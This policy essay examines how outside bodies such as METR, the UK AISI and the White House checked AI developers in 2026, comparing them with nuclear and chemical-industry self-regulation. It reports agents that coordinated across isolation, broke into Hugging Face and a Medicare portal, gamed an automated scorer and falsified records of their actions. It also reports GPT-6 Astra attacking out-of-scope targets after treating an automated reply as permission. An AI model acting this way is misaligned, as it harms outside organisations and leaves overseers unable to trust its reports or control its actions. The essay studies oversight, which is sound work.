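On July 29, OpenAI agreed to an investigation by the independent evaluator METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents mostly seemed to be trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. Some had falsified small parts of the records of their actions.

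A company's own report might have included all this, but readers would have had less reason to believe it. METR's criticism also led OpenAI to provide more evidence during the investigation. The original plan was for two days on site, but METR pointed out gaps in the data in its drafts, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. METR says OpenAI arranged the last visit to fill those gaps. By then, the number of transcripts, which record what each agent did and its written reasoning, had grown from about 285 to about 1,300.

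The day before the agreement, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation of such an incident would need, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's access at OpenAI met some of these requirements.

| What METR wanted for a thorough investigation | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
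| Complete transcripts, or the test environments, to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of agents' activity on their main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations of some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because the causes in training were outside the agreed scope |

The missing model and training data matter most for safety decisions. Without them, METR could describe how the agents behaved but couldn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the company's planned remedies. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, June 26 to July 13, but agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to break into OpenAI's own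 systems until July 19.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The three investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

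The investigators also worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. METR admits that this worry affected some drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB rarely has this problem, because an airline can't exclude it from a crash investigation for disliking its last report.

### What did OpenAI adopt?

METR's agreement covered what had happened but not OpenAI's remedies. METR therefore did not produce a list of recommendations, like the ones the NTSB gives an airline, that outsiders could use to check OpenAI's response item by item.

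OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as METR's report, announces changes but credits none to METR. The company now requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is isolating its test environments more strictly and training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It has also set clearer rules about who can halt a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI also paused some training.

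METR may have influenced some of these changes. OpenAI says its blog post and technical report came out of an extensive investigation, and METR understood that its own work had partly informed OpenAI's report. Both organisations also identified impossible tasks as a cause of the agents' behaviour. But OpenAI had strong reasons to make the changes even without outside advice. It estimated that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face.

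By November, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models inside and outside the company, including all internal tool use, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also agreed that month to give METR and three other evaluators access to unreleased models, training data and staff. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. This is much closer to the access METR wanted in July.

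METR's earlier work probably made it an obvious choice of evaluator, but other pressures explain the agreement at least as well. Altman had promised this kind of access in September, after Amodei did. OpenAI linked the agreement to its commitments under the White House accord, and California sued the company in the same week.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, and before METR had finished its inquiry, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. News about one company led another to check itself, as with the employers near a fined workplace in Johnson's study. But here the news was OpenAI's admission, and no inquiry had yet reported.

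Binding law might not have produced a report. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably fell outside the EU AI Act's reporting duties because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

### The UN panel's brief

The 40 experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI based their September brief on the incident on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, according to the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. They had no investigators at OpenAI, so their evidence probably also lacked anything that OpenAI had kept from METR.

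The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went further than METR in explaining what the incident might mean. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a goal that conflicted with what people wanted, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was.

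The panel chose to make no recommendations. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and presented them as options for decision-makers. This suits a body whose role UNRIC's *AI explained* describes as "scientific rather than regulatory", and 40 experts from different regions may find it easier to agree on evidence than on policy. But the panel asked nothing specific of OpenAI, so nobody can say whether the company complied with the brief.

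The brief is more likely to affect companies through governments. The panel noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, which is a good argument for having someone collect reports from all of them.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's search for other incidents led to an inquiry in Australia. On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent viewed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

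Most of the anger was about the delay. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, according to government records described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company waited 29 days, until September 10, to tell Services Australia, which runs the portal. OpenAI emailed an address for public tip-offs at 2:42 a.m., and staff didn't see the message until the following afternoon.

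Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach two weeks later and said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The government set up a taskforce that would also consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

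A parliamentary committee already holding an inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on October 6. Altman declined to attend, so the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who has far more influence over its decisions than the policy specialists who usually appear. Kwon began by apologizing and said OpenAI's response "was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had learned that it should warn those affected even when it had only partial information.

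Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties of breaches immediately and keep them updated. He said it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would add monitoring when it trained new models. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also said OpenAI would welcome compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which the Australian government was considering.

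The hearing probably didn't cause most of this. OpenAI had apologised to Australians in a blog post the week before, and it was already reviewing past tests because of Hugging Face. Albanese's criticism and the possibility of prosecution had given it enough reason to change how it notified victims. The hearing did get a senior executive to state the new policy publicly, so Australian officials can hold OpenAI to it after the next breach. OpenAI and the officials may still disagree about when "immediately" starts, since OpenAI could say it must first confirm what an agent did.

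The promises to notify and update people cost OpenAI little, but the review is more expensive. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. Kwon added that the share of its computing power devoted to alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage", but outsiders can't easily check that figure. None of the commitments he made in Sydney required OpenAI to withhold or delay a model.

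Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The committee could question OpenAI about the breach because the company had admitted it. Another developer that watched Kwon's apology might keep a similar discovery quiet, although a legal duty to report would make that riskier.

On November 23, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. They showed that the government had failed too. After OpenAI's email arrived, word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. The government now plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

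## Can a testing institute without a veto change a model before release?

The NTSB and METR investigate after something has gone wrong. A testing institute can reach a developer while engineers can still change the model. But AISI cannot stop a release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs.

The British government nonetheless says that AISI's findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". Narayan made this claim in an answer to Parliament in April 2026, and said that AISI had tested more than 30 models from leading companies. He named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic but did not identify any model or change.

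### From agreement to release

A test begins with a voluntary agreement. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST, it planned to work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Outsiders rarely see the terms of such deals. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant outside assessors access through one-off contracts and can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

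The developer then gives the testers much more than a customer would get. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that, to test safeguards against biological misuse, AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor for it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, including live scores from the classifiers that screen requests and answers for harmful content. With this access, testers can find weaknesses faster than criminals could, but some of the weaknesses they report would be very hard for an ordinary attacker to find.

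Companies seldom publish how much time testers get. AISI began work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings roughly once a week. Anthropic mentions daily contact at critical times. Both companies say these long collaborations uncover more than a single test before a launch does.

Testers share some findings before their final report. AISI would attack a prototype and tell OpenAI what it had found, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguard, and AISI would attack it again. In each round, the developer alone decides whether to repair the flaw, rely on another layer of protection, or accept the risk.

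AISI usually publishes its own account of a model after the developer has released it. AISI published its joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19, 2024, four weeks after the release, and its joint test of OpenAI's o1 on December 18, 13 days after. Its post on GPT-6 Astra came 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. A developer therefore decides whether to release a model without facing public criticism from AISI, although it may expect some later.

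### What the companies say they fixed

The most detailed evidence for Narayan's claim comes from the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on September 12, 2025.

| Tester and target | What the testers found | What the company changed | Before release? | Who attests it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks online | Two security flaws that an attacker could have used, in an attack that worked about half the time, to take over a user's session | Fixed the problem within one business day | Apparently after | OpenAI |
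| AISI: OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Weaknesses described in more than a dozen reports | Product settings, enforcement of its rules and classifier training | Work spanned two launches | OpenAI, which also reports AISI's view that the safeguards became much stronger |
| AISI and CAISI: Anthropic's classifiers, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | A range of weaknesses, one of which pointed to a problem in the overall design | Patched some weaknesses and restructured its safeguards to deal with the design problem | Some before, some after | Anthropic |

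The two institutes have confirmed these accounts only in general terms. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* welcomed the companies' posts and referred readers to them for the details. NIST (2025) said the posts described "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's work. Neither statement lists what the testers had recommended or what the companies had declined to do.

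OpenAI and Anthropic had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works, since the alternative might be compulsory testing. But they also admitted to serious flaws in products people were using, and the institutes could have contradicted them, so their accounts of the repairs are probably accurate. The accounts are less useful for judging how typical those repairs are, because each company chose its own examples.

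Narayan's claim is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports. He said that companies changed *models* before deployment, but most of the documented changes were to the safeguards around the models. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released version, so its best-known finding seems to have protected people only after launch. Some of the other fixes almost certainly came before a launch, because the testers were working on prototypes.

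The companies might have found some of these flaws without the institutes. OpenAI's biological safeguards, for example, also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing. OpenAI seems less likely to have found the problem that CAISI reported. CAISI's testers at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker, and saw the danger only after combining them with a weakness specific to AI agents. This required knowledge of both conventional hacking and AI, and OpenAI's own testers had evidently missed the danger.

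Later evidence from AISI shows that safeguards have improved, but not that AISI caused the improvement. Its testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a model from the next generation, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 government announcement. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it had tested.

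### Has any developer delayed a release because of a finding?

There seems to be no documented case in which a developer delayed or withheld a model because of an AISI or CAISI finding. The closest is Morgan Dwyer's testimony in New York that OpenAI had delayed launches to strengthen safeguards, but in ABC Color's account she did not attribute any delay to a government's finding.

Short delays could easily have gone unnoticed. Developers often set a launch date late, so a launch postponed by a week while engineers fixed a flaw would look like any other. The developer would have little reason to announce that a government tester had caused the delay.

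Tests can succeed without delaying a release. If a tester reports a flaw in June and engineers repair it the next day, a July launch can go ahead safely. A flaw that the developer can't fully repair before launch is a better test of an institute's influence.

### GPT-6 Astra

AISI made a finding of this kind about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing on September 3, 2026. AISI's testers placed the model in a simulated network with no real targets and gave it a security exercise with limits on what it was allowed to attack. They switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results, which AISI published on September 28. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, compromising software that other people's systems depend on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for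 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

The instructions might have been unclear, so AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the network were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a target outside that scope. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation, but thought it possible that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

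OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The evidence included a simulation of 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

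Both results can be right. OpenAI measured how often things went wrong in ordinary coding, which for Astra was about once in 1,600 tasks, while AISI tested the model in a hacking exercise with its classifiers off. A model can behave better than its predecessor most of the time and still be more likely to attack outsiders when it has the chance. A customer who read only OpenAI's result would have a very incomplete picture of the model.

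OpenAI probably knew about AISI's finding when it released Astra. AISI ran the tests before the release, and Socket described them on September 8, almost three weeks before AISI's post. OpenAI went ahead with the launch and relied on safeguards around the model. The released version had the classifiers that AISI had switched off, and OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers' copies of Astra used software tools. It said the monitoring took a significant amount of computing power.

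This resembles AISI's advice that isolation and monitoring may be necessary in addition to the standard safeguards. However, OpenAI based the new monitoring on a system it already ran internally, and it had tightened its internal controls because of the Hugging Face incident. AISI's result may have strengthened the case for extending the monitoring to customers, but OpenAI had enough reason to do so without that result.

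A similar sequence followed with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI published the result at the start of December, two weeks after the model went on sale, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public version had stricter protections and required extra checks for wider access.

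Outside OpenAI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by telling organisations to disconnect old systems and to treat any assessment of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date. So an institute that can't change a release may still help the people the model endangers, although here the public warning came after customers already had the model.

### Who decides whether AISI gets a model?

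AISI can't do any of this with a closed model before release unless the developer gives it access. Companies agreed to such testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, but within months Politico reported that AISI had failed to get access to some models. In May 2024, a House of Commons committee asked the government to name any developer that had refused, and to say what AISI had found, what developers had changed as a result, and whether any had declined to make a change, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. Checking Narayan's claim would require these facts, but his answer two years later included none of them.

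Pre-release tests had become routine by 2026, but on September 1 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and that similar American organisations got access. Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

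The American government may be the reason. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American officials had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

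AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. This doesn't necessarily contradict the official, because the policy was for American officials to review models first, and they may already have finished with Astra. It is less clear that the request explains Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* says Anthropic appears to have complied, but the company may have had its own reasons to keep such a dangerous model within a small group.

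If the White House's request did keep models from AISI, one government's informal request overrode another's. Britain had voluntary agreements with the developers, three years of cooperation and a better-funded institute. The White House's request had no more legal force than those agreements, but the US government regulates both companies' exports and had used export controls against two Anthropic models in June. The companies therefore had a much stronger reason to comply with the White House than with Britain.

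British ministers spent the next few weeks negotiating with Washington and the companies "to retain access", as Narayan put it in a speech on October 12, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He announced that AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, but the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's later test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that it did get new OpenAI models again. Narayan also said that a country that relies on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

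Cooperation is still voluntary for AI companies. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### The American review

The US government's own pre-release review of new models, set up by an executive order in June 2026, is also formally voluntary. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, criticised the plan in May, while officials were still discussing it. Under one option, the National Security Agency, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the director of national intelligence would have overseen the reviews, which would not necessarily have blocked a model. Hatheway objected that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight, and that industry executives would help design the review.

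The first objection soon looked weaker. In late June, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that Sam Altman told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer" for a time, and that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Hashim considered this effectively a licensing system and welcomed it, even though no standard defined what makes a model safe.

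OpenAI's delay was the kind of costly decision that no AISI finding is known to have produced, but it didn't rest on any published test result. Two White House offices reportedly decided to ask for it because of general concern about cyberattacks, and partly to give officials time to finish building their testing framework. OpenAI agreed because the request came from the White House, which had shown two weeks earlier, with Anthropic's Fable 5, that it was willing to do more than ask.

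CAISI, now CAISSI, has been poorly placed to supply the missing evidence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began to ask why the center had stopped publishing its results. Some critics fear that its new informal reporting line to the White House will lead officials to alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think it could bring the center more money and influence. Both may be right, because a confidential finding could strongly influence officials who can hold back a model, while the public would not know whether the finding or politics had decided the matter.

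### When private criticism failed at Peach Bottom

The American nuclear industry has relied on private criticism for much longer. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. INPO has no legal power to close a plant. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant roughly every two years. They rate the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and report in confidence to the chief executive of the company that runs it.

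*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, examines how this worked. The title refers to the risk that one company's accident could ruin the whole industry, which gave every chief executive a reason to care about the worst plant. INPO made use of this at private meetings, where its president showed the chief executives how each company had scored. The public never saw the ratings, but an executive with a bad one had to sit among the people whose opinion probably mattered most to him. The industry's insurer also took the ratings into account.

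It didn't always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but executives at its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, did little about it. On March 31, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room.

The company drew up a recovery plan, which INPO thought inadequate. In January 1988, after the company's executives had ignored INPO's criticism, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the board that the company's approach to managing nuclear plants had not fundamentally changed. Within months, the company's chairman and president had both left. The NRC did not let the plant restart until 1989.

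INPO's criticism was much the same before and after the shutdown, but after it the company was losing money every day on an idle plant and needed the NRC's permission to reopen it. That permission would be hard to get while the rest of the industry thought the company's managers unfit. The board could also replace the executives. Pate's letter seems to have determined who would leave and when, but the NRC's order had made it impossible for the company to carry on as before.

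Like INPO, AISI gives most of its criticism privately to the people who can act on it. In the Astra case, as at Peach Bottom, the organisation that received the criticism was free to carry on, but Britain had no equivalent of the NRC that could have intervened. AISI also lacks some of INPO's informal sources of pressure. Its access depends on each developer's continued consent, whereas a nuclear company that left INPO would have had to explain itself to its insurer and its peers. There is also no known meeting at which AI chief executives see one another's AISI results.

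### Does the need for access soften criticism?

An institute that needs a developer's permission for future tests has a reason to be gentle when it reports its results. METR admitted that a similar worry affected how it drafted its report on OpenAI. The government funds AISI, so it doesn't need developers' money, but it does need them to provide unreleased models and versions with the safeguards removed.

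Several of AISI's publications count against this objection. It published the Astra result even though OpenAI had just given it the model and the main result was bad for OpenAI. OpenAI kept working with the institute, supplying GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. AISI has also used stronger language than an institute mainly concerned with pleasing developers would have chosen. In a letter to the prime minister that Burnham had AISI publish on November 30, it wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

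AISI has been open about its own failures too. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that the agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given them open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they could do. The incident gives developers a legitimate reason to hesitate before handing over a dangerous model, though Anthropic is not known to have cited it when it withheld Mythos 5.1.

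But these examples come from what AISI chose to publish. If it had softened or dropped a finding to protect its access, outsiders probably wouldn't know. They also can't tell whether AISI has ever urged a developer to delay a launch, because it doesn't publish its private advice. Open-weight models offer a partial check, since AISI can test them without the developer's cooperation. If it criticized those models much more harshly than closed ones with similar flaws, that would suggest it was softening its findings to keep access.

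The British government's statements further support the objection. When ITPro asked about Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson didn't criticise Anthropic for withholding it, and said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". De Zoete's September letter to MPs acknowledged the missing model but stressed AISI's "trusted relationships" and its test of Astra. Ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, even while they were negotiating to keep it. A government that wants access to the next model has good reasons to be this polite, but it means that a company can turn AISI away without the government publicly criticising it.

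## Do these powers work without a threat of binding action behind them?

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI with no visible consequences, and one explanation is that Britain had nothing to threaten it with. On this view, a company heeds a body without enforcement power only because it fears a law, a lawsuit or an order from some other agency. Segerson and Miceli's model is a simple version of this view, in which a firm weighs the cost of a voluntary measure against the likely cost of legislation and spends nothing if there is no chance of legislation.

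The rival view is that people in and around a company can discipline it without the state's help. Other executives shame it in private, staff absorb new norms, neighbours complain, and engineers copy what works elsewhere. The executives Fisse and Braithwaite interviewed minded losing prestige even when their companies lost no money, which fits this view well.

Most companies face peer pressure and the threat of penalties at the same time, which makes the two views hard to test. Researchers need an industry where peers push hard but nobody penalizes broken promises, and the American chemical industry came close.

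### Chemical companies that policed themselves

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of six codes with more than 100 management practices, and required every member to join. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution.

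The codes required each company to keep reducing its waste, but didn't say by how much. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association held thousands of meetings and forums a year, where the leading companies could identify those falling behind and put pressure on them, so this was a fair test of informal pressure.

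King and Lenox used reports that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, filed with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same industry.

Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In some of the analyses they improved more slowly. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that check is based on little data, because it relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. It is safer to conclude that the programme didn't speed up members' progress than that it slowed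 it. The study covers only emissions, and members may have done better on accidents or worker safety.

Evidence from the rest of the industry gives the rival view some support. Total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members cut theirs faster after 1990 while members continued at their earlier pace. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The programme may also have drawn campaigners' attention to the companies outside it.

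The result also fits poorly with a simple version of the first view, because chemical companies did face a background threat. The EPA already regulated them, and they had set up Responsible Care partly because they feared more regulation. But a new law would have applied to every company, and each member was protected by the programme whether or not it cut its own emissions. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified this kind of collective-action problem in the programme. King and Lenox add that membership could work as a "smoke screen", since outsiders couldn't tell a diligent member from a lazy one.

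So a threat needs a specific target. INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspection body, had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close an individual plant, as it did at Peach Bottom. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* reports King's later conclusion that effective programmes discipline their members through campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

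### Promises made under threat

How officials make a threat seems to matter too. The EPA offers smaller penalties to companies that look for their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find which ones improved their compliance after committing to police themselves.

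Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep theirs.

One explanation for the finding on explicit threats is that a manager who signs up under threat mainly wants the threat to go away, and signing may be enough to achieve that. Another is that the threatened companies were less willing to begin with, since willing companies volunteer before anyone threatens them and regulators presumably save their threats for companies they distrust. Every facility in the study was subject to a law with inspectors and fines, so the finding doesn't show that companies behave well when they have nothing to fear. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace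 enforcement.

Regular inspection seems to do more than a loud threat to get promises kept, but outsiders can rarely inspect an AI developer without its consent. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to extract pledges from developers at a tense hearing. The developers with the worst records, whose promises would matter most, are probably also the least likely to keep them.

### Pulp mills that went beyond the law

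The best evidence for the rival view comes from *Shades of Green* (2003), by Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton. They studied 14 pulp mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the American states of Washington and Georgia. They compared the mills' pollution, including the chlorinated compounds that bleaching releases into water, and interviewed managers, regulators and environmental activists.

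Many mills polluted less than their permits allowed. Differences in national regulation explained little of the variation between mills. Managers' attitudes and pressure from local communities and environmental groups mattered more. The book calls this outside pressure the mill's "social licence". Some mills spent money on reducing smells that were legal but that their neighbours objected to.

Yet the mills had made their largest cuts in pollution after governments required the whole industry to install expensive equipment. Their voluntary measures were generally cheaper. Activists could also put legal pressure on a mill, for example by objecting when it applied for a new permit, so the force of the social licence came partly from the law.

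Fourteen mills is a small sample, and pulp mills are unusually exposed to social pressure because they can't move and their neighbours can smell them. People who live near an AI developer's offices can't tell whether its new model is good at breaking into computer networks, so social pressure on AI companies depends heavily on testers and on the companies' own disclosures. That pressure seems more likely to produce cheap improvements than long delays.

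### An order and an accord

In 2026, the US government tried both binding and non-binding approaches on AI developers. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive that used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for all users that night. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days.

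Researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to obtain information about how to carry out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce similar results. It complained that the government's letter gave no specific details and said that such a standard would halt nearly all new releases. But it obeyed before making these arguments. The department lifted the controls on June 30, once Anthropic added safeguards that route some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

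The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it contains no penalty.

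Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord's four layers. There is some public evidence on each layer, mostly about OpenAI.

| Layer | What the signatories agreed to do | Evidence that they have done it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking | OpenAI has widened its monitoring, but it began doing so after the Hugging Face incident and before the Accord |
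| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Many developers already had safety teams |
| Outside auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | In November, OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other evaluators access, and linked this to the Accord |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive the teams' and auditors' reports | OpenAI has had a safety committee of its board since 2024 |

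Only OpenAI's agreement with the evaluators looks like a new step, but Altman had promised that kind of access before there was an Accord to comply with. There seems to be no comparable public account of what the other five signatories changed because of the Accord. They may still act, since they have until the end of December to hire outside auditors.

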